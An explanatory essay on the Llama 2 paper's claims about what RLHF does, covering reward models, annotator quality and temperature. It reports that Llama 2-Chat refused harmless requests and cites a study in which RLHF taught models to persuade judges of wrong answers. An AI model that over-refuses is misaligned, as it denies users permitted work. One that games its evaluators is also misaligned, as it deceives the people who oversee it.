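# Thomas Scialom and the Llama 2 Paper's Observations on What RLHF Does to a Model

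## Scialom, Llama 2-Chat and how the model was trained

Llama 2 is a family of large language models that Meta released on 18 July 2023. Its base models only continue text. Meta made Llama 2-Chat, the version for conversation, by training the base models further, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer.

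*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is a long technical paper that describes the whole process, with most of its pages on data, training and safety tests. A section of about two pages near the end, "Learnings and Observations", makes four claims: that RLHF can make a model surpass the people who annotate its data, that RLHF changes the effect of sampling temperature differently for different prompts, that the chat model has a sense of time, and that it can use tools nobody trained it to use. Thomas Scialom is listed last of the paper's 68 authors and is one of its two corresponding authors. He has since discussed several of these ideas at length in interviews.

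### Scialom before Llama 2

Scialom had worked in quantitative trading for about five years when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made him want to understand the technology behind it, as he recalled in Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4*, a 2024 podcast interview. He then took a doctorate at Sorbonne University, jointly with a company called Recital, on generating text with reinforcement learning. He describes some of that work as RLHF without the human, because a university lab could not pay people to rate outputs all day and used a discriminator (a model that scores text) instead. The link to Llama 2 is fairly direct, since Touvron and colleagues cite two of his 2020 papers when they explain their training, one on fine-tuning a model on its own best-ranked samples and one on how a scoring model loses accuracy when the text it scores changes.

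At Meta, Scialom worked on Galactica, a language model for science that the company put online in November 2022 and took down within days, after loud criticism from scientists and others. In a September 2023 interview, Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 713*, he put part of the blame on the website, which oversold a bare base model as something that could write a paper. ChatGPT came out two weeks after Galactica. Scialom was working on a version that followed instructions, which he calls Meta's first annotation project for RLHF, but Meta never opened it to the public. Toolformer, a language model trained to call outside tools, followed in February 2023. Timo Schick led the project, and Scialom says the idea was his own.

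He then moved to Llama 2, where he had an annotation budget "in millions of dollars" and was responsible for producing a chat model that could compete with GPT-3.5. AI Pulse's conference biography, *Thomas Scialom*, describes him as leading Meta's large language models team. The Next Web (2026) reported that after Llama 4, Meta dissolved AGI Foundations, the team responsible for the Llama models.

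Scialom says the Llama 2 team found little guidance in the published literature. They did not know whether a chat model needed a hundred thousand annotations or ten million, which algorithm to run, or how often to retrain.

### Examples and comparisons

Touvron and colleagues first trained a set of base models on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text, at four sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A base model continues the text it is given. To get it to answer questions, the team used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. They began with a public collection of instruction data, but found that many third-party sources lacked variety and quality. So they set aside millions of those examples and paid vendors for new ones, in which the annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. One example in the paper is a rhyming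 poem for remembering the first ten chemical elements.

The team stopped at 27,540 annotations. They had manually checked the model's own answers and found them often competitive with the handwritten ones, so they shifted their effort to comparisons.

For each comparison, the annotator wrote a prompt and saw two answers from two different versions of the model, sampled at varying temperatures. (Temperature is a number that divides the model's score for each possible next token before sampling, so a higher value gives more varied text.) The annotator had to choose one answer and rate it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Helpfulness and safety had separate guidelines, and the safety guidelines emphasized adversarial prompts.

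Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons. Nathan Lambert, who helped lead RLHF research at the AI company Hugging Face, first guessed that they cost $20 million, then lowered his estimate to about $8 million in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. The comparisons arrived in weekly batches. Meta used each batch to improve the scoring model, then used the scoring model to improve the chat model. The improved chat model's answers differed from the ones the scoring model had seen, so Meta collected new comparisons of the latest answers to keep the scores accurate.

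### The reward models

The scoring model, called the reward model, is a copy of the chat model with a new last layer. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a single score instead of a probability for each next token. The team copied the chat model because a reward model with less knowledge than the model it scores could give high scores to made-up answers that sound confident.

Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict and a single model would have had to handle both. Each learned from the comparisons (plus some open-source preference data) through a ranking loss:

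$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ the other answer, $r_\theta$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the margin $m$ is zero and the two answers have equal scores, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13. Training lowers the loss, so it raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The margin is larger where the annotator marked the choice as significantly better, so the scores must be further apart to reach the same loss.

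This formula uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine what a single score means. This matters because the paper's main plot for the claim about annotators consists of such scores. However, Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate a set of answers on a seven-point scale, and the scores were well calibrated against those ratings.

The reward models were moderately good at predicting human preferences. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the annotator's choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy was 81% when one answer was significantly better and 55% when the two were nearly tied. On safety comparisons, the safety model was more accurate in the clear cases, at 94%, and about as poor on near-ties.

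### Five rounds of RLHF

Once it had reward models, Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5. Through V4, it used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. For each prompt, the latest model generates several answers, the reward model scores them, and the best one becomes a new training example, which the model learns to imitate much as in SFT. Lambert noted in Interconnects that the paper gives no loss function for this step and inferred that it must be the ordinary next-token loss. A reader who had corresponded with the Llama 2 team similarly described the step as ranking followed by SFT, in a comment on the newsletter of Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model research.

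Only the 70-billion-parameter model went through the sampling. The smaller chat models trained on its selected answers, so some of their ability is second-hand.

The team trained V3 only on samples from V2, and the model got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines. From then on they mixed in the best samples from all earlier rounds, which fixed the problem, though Touvron and colleagues give no figures. After V3 they also added a separate fine-tuning step, Ghost Attention, so that the model would keep following an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after the first few turns of a conversation.

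After V4 the team put a second algorithm on top, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Rejection sampling generates a whole dataset from a fixed model and then trains on it. PPO generates one answer per prompt, updates the model from the score, and generates the next answers with the updated model. Its reward for an answer $g$ to a prompt $p$ was

$$R(g \mid p) = \tilde{R}_c(g \mid p) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(g \mid p)\,\|\,\pi_0(g \mid p)\big)$$

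The term $\tilde{R}_c$ is a rescaled reward-model score. It comes from the safety model if the prompt has a safety tag or if the safety score falls below 0.15, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. The other term is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, drifts from the starting model, $\pi_0$. Without such a penalty, a model can produce answers that score well but that people dislike.

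The team knew this danger and checked for it with a second reward model trained on other people's data. They saw no divergence. But Llama 2-Chat's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 compared the answers than when Meta's own reward models did, although GPT-4 still preferred the latest version more than 60% of the time. Human raters judged the two nearly even. Over about 4,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%.

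### What the four claims rest on

The evidence behind the four claims is much thinner than the evidence for the training method, and it varies a lot in kind.

- For the claim that RLHF goes beyond human supervision, there is a plot of reward-model scores for successive versions of the chat model, from SFT to late RLHF. The rest is argument, with two citations to outside studies.
- For temperature, there is a small experiment with 10 creative and 10 factual prompts, 25 answers each, at 15 temperatures.
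- For the sense of time, the team tried dozens of examples by hand and printed a few. Before that they had trained the model on 1,000 SFT examples about dates.
- For tools, there is one transcript in which the model plans a sequence of tool calls, and one table of scores on three sets of arithmetic problems, with a calculator available.

The four findings are better described as what "our tuning process revealed", the phrase used at the start of the section, than as findings about RLHF. They are easy to misread because the discussion chapter's introduction refers to interesting properties "observed with RLHF". Only the claims about annotators and temperature compare RLHF versions with the SFT model. The time result came after some SFT, and the conclusion that Touvron and colleagues draw from it is about what the model had already learned from next-token training. They attribute tool use to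 "alignment", which covers both SFT and RLHF.

These are also collective claims, and Scialom's own statements don't always match them. In interviews he is less precise about numbers, recalling the SFT set as about 10,000 examples, and he makes stronger claims about causes. When the Latent Space hosts asked how much of the improvement after pretraining came from RLHF and how much from SFT, he answered "100% to RLHF". The paper gives RLHF a great deal of credit but no such figure. The paper attributes the missing 34-billion-parameter model to a lack of time for red-teaming (having people try to provoke bad outputs). Scialom was franker on the Super Data Science Podcast. When the host suggested that the model's poor safety score had held it back, he agreed that this was one of the main reasons.

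### First reactions

People first reacted to the release as a whole, mostly with enthusiasm. In *Llama 2*, his release-week review for Interconnects, Lambert wrote that it was the first open model to convince him it was on ChatGPT's level, except in coding. In *Llama 2, Flash-Attention 2, and More*, Raschka gave Meta credit for a very detailed 77-page report.

The paper did not describe its pretraining data in the same detail. In Latent Space's *Llama 2*, a podcast recorded on the day of release, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the first Llama paper had described its data so fully that others could more or less rebuild it. He wondered whether Meta had withheld the details this time because of lawsuits over pirated books. Willison had also found that the model refused harmless requests, which soon became the common complaint. When he asked for all the animal emoji, it refused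 on the ground that this would be disrespectful. Others found that it would not explain how to "kill" a process, which means to stop a running program. In his follow-up for Interconnects, Lambert leaned towards the explanation that Meta had optimised for too long against imperfect reward models, and he noted that Meta's appendix reported refusals on up to 27% of borderline requests. Two months later, Scialom mentioned the same complaint, along with weak coding, and told the Super Data Science Podcast that for a first release on this scale he preferred a model that was too safe.

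The four claims got less attention, and some got more than others. Lambert covered the claims about annotators and temperature in his first Interconnects post. His follow-up added tool use, which he and Willison had also discussed on the Latent Space podcast. Lambert didn't mention the sense of time in either post. Lawrence Wu covered all four claims in *Paper Summary*, a blog post of 23 July 2023.

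## The argument that RLHF takes a model past its annotators

When the Llama 2 project began, many of the team preferred training on written answers to training on comparisons, because a written answer shows the model every word it should produce, while a comparison only shows which of two answers a person liked more. By the end, Touvron and colleagues argued that RLHF had made the model a better writer than its annotators, and that written answers "may no longer be the gold standard". Nathan Lambert said on Latent Space's *RLHF 201* in early 2024 that the passage read like the work of language researchers who had been sceptical of reinforcement learning and were surprised that it worked.

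### From copying to choosing

The argument starts with the problems with imitation. Annotators differ a lot in how they write, and some of their answers are poor. SFT teaches the model the whole range, including the poor answers. A model that copies people should also write no better than the best of them.

Comparisons are supposed to avoid both problems, because judging is easier than writing. Touvron and colleagues point out that people who are not accomplished artists can still appreciate and criticise art. Scialom's favourite example is a haiku about language models. He told Latent Space that he would be terrible at writing one but could say which of two he preferred. Touvron and colleagues add that annotators arguably vary less when they compare answers than when they write them. The reward model therefore learns quickly to give bad answers low scores, and training makes those answers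 rarer. The model also sometimes samples an answer that even the best annotator would not have written. The annotator can still recognise it as the better of two, and training can then reinforce it.

The weaker claim in this argument is that removing the bad answers makes a model as good as its annotators are on their best days. Scialom told Super Data Science in 2023 that if a model imitates you and you sample it ten times, you get some of your best work and some of your worst, and you can tell it which was best. The stronger claim, that the model can go beyond the annotators' best, requires another source of ability, which Scialom says is pretraining. A base model has already been trained on code by bad, average and excellent programmers, so it can draw on more than the annotators show it.

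### How Scialom came to believe it

Scialom did not hold this view at first. He told Latent Space that he first planned to buy another 100,000 written answers and "a bit of preference" data, the latter because everyone else was doing it. Training a model on its own output struck him as weird and not very robust.

A few weeks into the project, a human evaluation compared the model's answers with those annotators had written for the same prompts. The model's answer was usually better. Scialom first thought the annotators must be pretty bad, so he looked at the answers himself and concluded that the model was simply good.

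Scialom applied the lesson to Llama 3. A new base model needs some example answers before RLHF can begin, and the Llama 2 team had paid people to write them. For Llama 3, he expected human answers to be worse than what Llama 2 could produce, so the team had Llama 2 answer the prompts instead. Llama 3's post-training used "basically, almost" no human-written answers, he said, though people still compared outputs.

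This is the background to his remark that "100%" of the improvement came from RLHF. The figure is hard to take as a measurement, because in the same answer he said that RLHF could not start without SFT, and a year earlier he had told Super Data Science that experiments at this scale cost too much to test every factor separately. Llama 3 also makes it harder to separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation, since its first chat training was again imitation, using examples generated by an RLHF-trained model.

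### What choosing can gain

A judge can improve a model's output by picking the best of several answers. Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a prompt is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the mean. A random answer scores 0 on average. If a perfect judge picks the best of two answers, its pick scores 0.56 on average. The best of ten scores 1.54, and the best of a hundred scores 2.51.

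Real judges make mistakes. Let $s_1, \dots, s_N$ be the judge's scores for the $N$ answers, on the same scale, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and true quality. If the two are jointly normal, the expected quality of the answer with the highest score is

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho \cdot \mathbb{E}[\max(s_1, \dots, s_N)]$$

so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 gets half the gain.

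| Answers sampled | Gain in the judge's own score | Gain in true quality when the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

Even this mediocre judge removes most of the bad answers. Before selection, 16% of answers are more than one standard deviation below the mean, and picking the best-scoring of ten reduces that to about 3%. So the modest part of the argument, about removing the annotators' worst work, doesn't need a very good judge.

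Finding the best answer is harder. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality chooses correctly about 89% of the time when two answers are three standard deviations apart, but only 54% of the time when they are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Meta's reward models were likewise accurate on clear pairs and little better than chance on near-ties. The helpfulness model's overall accuracy of 63% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.4, though that is a correlation with annotators' choices, which are an imperfect guide to quality.

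Near-ties among the best answers also become more common as the number of samples grows. Two random answers differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and second best of a hundred differ by less than 0.4. With more samples, the judge therefore has to make finer distinctions, which it is worst at.

Touvron and colleagues plotted real data for the table's middle column. They sampled up to 100 answers per prompt and found that the highest reward kept rising with the number of samples while the median stayed flat. They call the gap between the two curves the potential gain from rejection sampling. This gain is in reward, and the gain in quality is smaller unless the reward model is perfect.

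### What Meta measured

The same problem affects the paper's main plot for this claim. It shows the scores of successive versions of Llama 2-Chat shifting to the right, from the SFT models to the RLHF ones, as the lowest-scoring answers disappear. Meta's own reward model gave the scores, and training had pushed Llama 2-Chat towards answers that this kind of reward model scored highly, so some shift to the right was close to guaranteed. In the example above, the plot would show twice the true improvement. Meta's check of the scores against human ratings gives some reason to think that part of the improvement was real. But the plot only compares versions of the model with each other, so it cannot show that any of them had passed the annotators.

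The comparisons with ChatGPT reduce the first problem but not the second. By the scores of Meta's reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third round of RLHF, though Meta acknowledged that these scores might be biased towards its own model. The lead was smaller with more independent judges. The win rate was just over 60% with GPT-4 as the judge and, leaving out ties, about 53% with human raters, who saw only helpfulness prompts.

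The human raters also disagreed with one another a good deal. On Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for helpfulness, with lower scores when two models were closely matched, as Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT were. For safety, they scored between 0.70 and 0.95. The argument depends on people being more consistent as judges than as writers. That may well be true, but the paper does not measure how consistent they are as writers.

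The paper's only direct comparison of the model's writing with the annotators' is the manual check of 180 examples that led the team to shift its effort to preference annotation. This may be the evaluation Scialom remembers, although the paper's description of the model's answers as "often competitive" is weaker than saying they were better most of the time. The model in that check had been through SFT but not RLHF. If it already matched the people it was imitating, then RLHF did not bring it to their level, and imitation may not have the ceiling described in the argument.

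### Why imitation might be enough

Zhou and colleagues (2023) offer a good explanation for this in *LIMA*, which Touvron and colleagues cite in support of their small SFT dataset. *LIMA* proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. Human judges rated the resulting model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

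If the hypothesis is roughly right, the model mostly learns from an annotator's answer that it should be helpful and answer the question, and it then does so using everything it learned from trillions of words. So it could easily write a better poem than the annotator whose example taught it that users sometimes want poems.

A model trained by imitation can also outperform its sources by averaging out their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only on chess games by players rated up to 1000. With its moves sampled at low temperature, it played at a rating of about 1500. Different players make different mistakes, and a model that picks the most common move avoids many of them. Chess is a much narrower task than conversation, but the result shows that an imitator can be better than the best of its sources.

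Given this evidence, the paper's claim that models' ability to surpass annotators is "fundamentally driven by RLHF" looks too strong. That doesn't make RLHF useless, since the later versions of Llama 2-Chat did improve, and the smaller model, at 43% against GPT-4, still loses most of the time.

### The two studies cited as proof

For that phrase the paper cites two studies from early 2023. Neither one compares a model with and without RLHF.

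Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, had ChatGPT sort 6,183 tweets and news articles into categories, such as whether a tweet was about content moderation. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average than workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Touvron and colleagues cite this result for the "superior writing abilities" of language models, but it tested labelling, which is a form of judging. The researchers defined accuracy as agreement with research assistants trained for the job, so no model could have beaten those assistants on it. ChatGPT agreed with itself more often (91% at the default temperature) than the assistants agreed with each other (79%), but that doesn't show its labels were more accurate than theirs.

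A follow-up study is evidence against RLHF as the cause. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (2023) extended the comparison to two open models, LLaMA and FLAN. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), open models such as FLAN also beat the crowd workers and came close to ChatGPT. FLAN's developers trained it on supervised examples, without RLHF.

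The other citation, *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (2023), does concern writing. Huang, Kwak and An asked ChatGPT to explain in one sentence why a tweet was or wasn't implicitly hateful. On 100 tweets, raters found its explanations clearer than human ones, at 5.39 against 4.68 on a seven-point scale, and about equally informative. The human explanations came from an existing dataset and could be very short. The one printed in the paper reads, in full, "non-white people are enemies". ChatGPT's were complete sentences with reasons, so its higher clarity score may be weak evidence about what a person could write if asked to explain.

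Huang and colleagues also found that explanations can sway human judges, which should worry anyone who relies on their judgments. They asked people to judge the tweets that the dataset labelled hateful but ChatGPT did not. People leaned towards "not hateful", and leaned further that way after reading ChatGPT's explanation. After reading the human explanation of the same tweets, they leaned towards "hateful". Huang and colleagues warn that a convincing model could mislead people when it is wrong.

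### When judges reward the wrong thing

Wen and colleagues (2024) tested that danger in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and compared the verdicts with the known answers. After ordinary RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming ones. This happened without anyone training the models to deceive, because they were rewarded for answers that looked right, which was easier to improve than accuracy.

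Scialom's haiku example obscures this problem because being preferred by most people is a large part of what makes a poem better, so the judge can hardly be wrong. A program works or fails whatever the judge thinks of it, and checking it may take as much skill as writing it. Judging is much easier than writing for poems, but only slightly easier for code that a person has to read in a few minutes, and it can be no easier at all when the annotator doesn't know the subject.

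*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2025) offers newer support for the idea that the gap between judging and writing matters, though for models more than for people. A developer can train a model directly on preference data, or first train a reward model on that data and then use it to score the model's new answers. The second method adds no new human information and may lose some, yet it usually works better. The paper's best-supported explanation is that a model that judges answers is often simpler to learn than one that writes them. Once training has found a simple judge, it only has to search among the writing models that score well with that judge, which takes less data. In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, the second method did better, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging.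 This explains why a reward model is useful, but doesn't show that its scores are right.

### Taking the person out of the loop

For tasks with a checkable answer, developers have increasingly replaced the human judge with an automatic one. Lambert and colleagues named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tulu 3* (2024). A program compares the model's final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or runs its code against tests. The approach spread quickly after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model this way with no SFT. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for these tasks because models can learn to exploit one.

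Scialom had half expected human-written answers to work better for code. He told Latent Space in 2024 that the usual intuition was to have people write the code, since it is either right or wrong, but that RLHF generally gave better results because it was cheaper and easier to scale. He was right that reinforcement learning would beat handwritten answers for code, though the newer method does not use human preferences.

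Automatic checking also makes it possible to ask whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With one attempt, the trained models won. With tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. The authors concluded that training had made the model more likely to give answers it could already give, and had narrowed its range in the process. (Loss of variety after RLHF is part of the paper's claim about temperature.)

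Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) disputed this, arguing that a base model given hundreds of attempts sometimes reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models still did better than the base models. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer than usual, more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the base model failed no matter how many times it tried. Yue and colleagues' result may therefore be partly due to short training runs.

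The Llama 2 claim depends only partly on this dispute, because Yue and colleagues compare a trained model with its own base model, while Touvron and colleagues compare theirs with annotators. A base model trained on much of the public internet can produce better writing than a given annotator would, and training that only makes it do so more often would still take the model past that annotator. Yue and colleagues' result would rule out the more ambitious reading, in which the model gains abilities through exploration that were in neither the annotators nor the pretraining data.

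Selection also has a practical limit. If a model gives a good answer once in a thousand tries, a hundred samples have less than a 10% chance of including one, and an annotator with two samples will nearly always be choosing between bad answers. Scialom told Latent Space that for Llama 3 his team suggested a method for such cases, which he called "teacher critic". When both answers are very bad, as can happen with code, the annotator picks the better one and edits it until it is correct. The model then trains on the corrected answer, as in SFT, which can improve it where its own samples never would.

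## The claim that RLHF changes temperature to suit the prompt

Picking the best of several answers only helps if the answers differ, and raising the temperature is the usual way to vary them. Touvron and colleagues noticed that after RLHF, a higher temperature still gave them varied poems but hardly changed the model's answers to factual questions. They believed nobody had reported this before, and called it "in-context temperature rescaling". The name can mislead, because the user sets the temperature and RLHF can only change the scores that the temperature acts on.

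### How temperature works

At each step, a language model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. The chance of sampling that token is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. When $T$ is close to zero, the highest-scoring token almost always wins. As $T$ rises, the probabilities become more equal. The scores and the temperature appear only as the ratio $z_i/T$, so multiplying every score by 3 has exactly the same effect as dividing the temperature by 3. If training spreads a model's scores out, the model behaves as though someone had turned its temperature down, and the user needs a higher setting to get the old variety back.

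Meta noticed this while generating answers for rejection sampling. The team plotted the highest reward among the samples at several temperatures for an SFT model and an RLHF model. The best temperature changed during training, and for the RLHF model it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when the team drew 10 to 100 answers. This is decent evidence that RLHF makes a model's choices less varied overall, but the plot doesn't separate the results by type of prompt.

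### Ten creative prompts and ten factual ones

The team's small experiment compared creative instructions, such as "Write a poem", with factual ones, such as asking for a capital city. The team drew 25 answers to each from the SFT model and from successive RLHF versions, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5.

The Llama 2 paper measured variety with Self-BLEU. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, scores a text by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each of the 25 answers against the other 24 and averages the results. A high value means the answers share much of their wording.

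On creative prompts, Self-BLEU fell as the temperature rose, at about the same rate in the RLHF versions as in the SFT model. On factual prompts, the slope flattened with successive versions, until the model gave much the same answer even at high temperatures. Touvron and colleagues concluded that RLHF "learns to adapt the temperature" to the type of prompt.

### Could one factor explain both slopes?

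Different slopes are not enough to show that RLHF changes temperature to suit the prompt, because multiplying the scores by the same factor for every prompt would also produce them. Suppose a model has only two answers to each prompt. The right answer to a factual question leads by 4 points, while the favourite answer to a creative one leads by only 0.5. Suppose RLHF then triples every score.

| Prompt | Score gap | Top answer's probability at T = 1.5 | Chance that two samples match at T = 0.1 | Chance that two samples match at T = 1.5 |
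|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, before | 4 | 93.5% | 100% | 88% |
| Factual, after | 12 | 99.97% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Creative, before | 0.5 | 58% | 99% | 51% |
| Creative, after | 1.5 | 73% | 100% | 61% |

The matching rates in the last two columns stand in for Self-BLEU. Before the change, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 lowers the factual prompt's matching rate by 12 points, and afterwards by less than a tenth of a point. The creative prompt's rate falls by 47 points before the change and 39 after. RLHF did the same thing to both prompts, yet the factual slope nearly disappears while most of the creative one remains.

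There is a sharper test. If RLHF multiplies all scores by a factor $k$, then the RLHF model at temperature $T$ gives exactly the same distribution of answers as the SFT model at $T/k$:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}_{\text{RLHF}}(T) = \text{Self-BLEU}_{\text{SFT}}(T/k)$$

On a plot, the RLHF curve would be the SFT curve stretched sideways by the same factor $k$ for both creative and factual prompts. The claim is right only if the two kinds of prompt need different stretches.

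Touvron and colleagues compared slopes and didn't estimate a stretch for either kind of prompt. If the creative curve stayed where it was, its $k$ is about 1, the factual curve needs a much larger one, and the claim is right. But they describe the creative slope only as "comparable" to the SFT model's, which would also fit the same $k$ for both kinds of prompt. In the example above, the two possibilities differ by 8 points in a fall of nearly 50, which would be hard to see with ten prompts of each kind. The result is therefore compatible with a non-uniform stretch but doesn't establish one.

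Self-BLEU also complicates the results on factual prompts because it compares wording. An SFT model might answer "Paris" once and "The capital of France is Paris" another time, and Self-BLEU would count these as different answers. If RLHF taught the model a standard phrasing, the factual curve would flatten even if the model were no surer of the fact than before.

### Evidence from calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Base models are often fairly well calibrated, but RLHF tends to make them overconfident. Researchers have tried to correct this by adjusting the temperature, and their results give some evidence on whether a single temperature is enough to do so.

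In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran what they called a quick experiment on an RLHF model. Its calibration looked very poor, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three evaluations, as one would expect if RLHF had multiplied all the scores by about 2.5. They couldn't have tested poems this way, because calibration only makes sense where there is a right answer. They also warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no single temperature could correct.

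In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had less success with a single temperature on Llama 2-Chat itself. They measured the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, one fitted temperature reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's gap only from 0.298 to 0.270. They then trained a small extra network to choose a separate temperature for every token, which reduced the gap to 0.125. They argue that this worked better because overconfidence after RLHF varies a lot with the type of token.

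Much of that improvement came from their loss function, which trained the network towards uncertainty wherever the model was wrong. With an ordinary loss, the gap was 0.226. For the 13-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, a single temperature did almost as well as separate ones (0.065 against 0.061). *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports another case where one temperature fell short. The confidence GPT-4 stated in words was better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

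I take these results to mean that the sharpening is probably somewhat uneven.

 But they concern tokens within an answer, and unevenness between tokens is a different thing from a difference between creative and factual prompts.

### Why prompts might differ

Touvron and colleagues don't explain why RLHF would treat prompts differently, but their PPO objective, with its penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, suggests a reason. The model that maximises it exactly is

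$$\pi^*(g \mid p) \propto \pi_0(g \mid p)\, \exp\!\big(\tilde{R}_c(g \mid p)/\beta\big)$$

RLHF leaves the relative odds of two poems unchanged if they get the same reward, but shifts the odds towards a right answer if it gets a higher reward than a wrong one. So RLHF should narrow the model's outputs most where the reward model scores one response clearly above the others, which is roughly what the claim describes.

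The difficulty is that Meta set $\beta$ to only 0.005 for the largest model. At that value, a reward difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Meta had rescaled the rewards so that 0.05 is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and two poems will often differ by more than that, so with enough training the model would converge on a single poem too. Meta stopped PPO after 200 to 400 iterations, and the remaining variety may be partly due to when training ended. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's responses, a measure of their unpredictability, fell continuously during RLHF.

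### How much variety is lost, and at which stage

The claim compares RLHF versions with the SFT model, and few studies of diversity make that comparison. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made it in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to summarise Reddit posts, using either SFT alone or SFT followed by PPO. They then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, based on how often outputs contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference.

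Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference either, though Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers. They also tried a larger $\beta$, which should have kept the model closer to the SFT model and preserved more variety, but variety fell. The formula above is therefore at best a rough guide to what training does.

Other studies compare chat models with base models, which mixes the effects of SFT and RLHF. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, asked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models to invent 100 customers each. The chat model's customers were nearly all women and came from only three countries. They were all between 28 and 35, while the base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70. On a different prompt, the average entropy of the chat model's next-token choices was 0.96 bits,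 compared with 1.48 for the base model.

Mohammadi also found that the chat model's 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was" fell into four clusters. When he altered one to continue with "She was not", the model eventually returned to one of its usual descriptions. A lower temperature doesn't easily explain this, and he saw no such behaviour in the base model at low temperatures. He concluded that the two models differ in kind.

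Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of next-token choices, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. A value of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Base models typically had 2 to 5 times as many choices as their aligned versions, and the ratio peaked at 10 when the prompt was a string of random tokens. Multiplying all the scores by a single factor can produce a ratio that varies by task. In the two-answer example, tripling the scores cuts the effective number of choices at $T = 1.5$ by 21% for the factual prompt and 9% for the creative one.

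Yang and colleagues gave the aligned models their official chat templates, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation, so these comparisons vary the prompt's format as well as the model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), citing *The Price of Format* (2025), write in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that chat templates reduce diversity by themselves.

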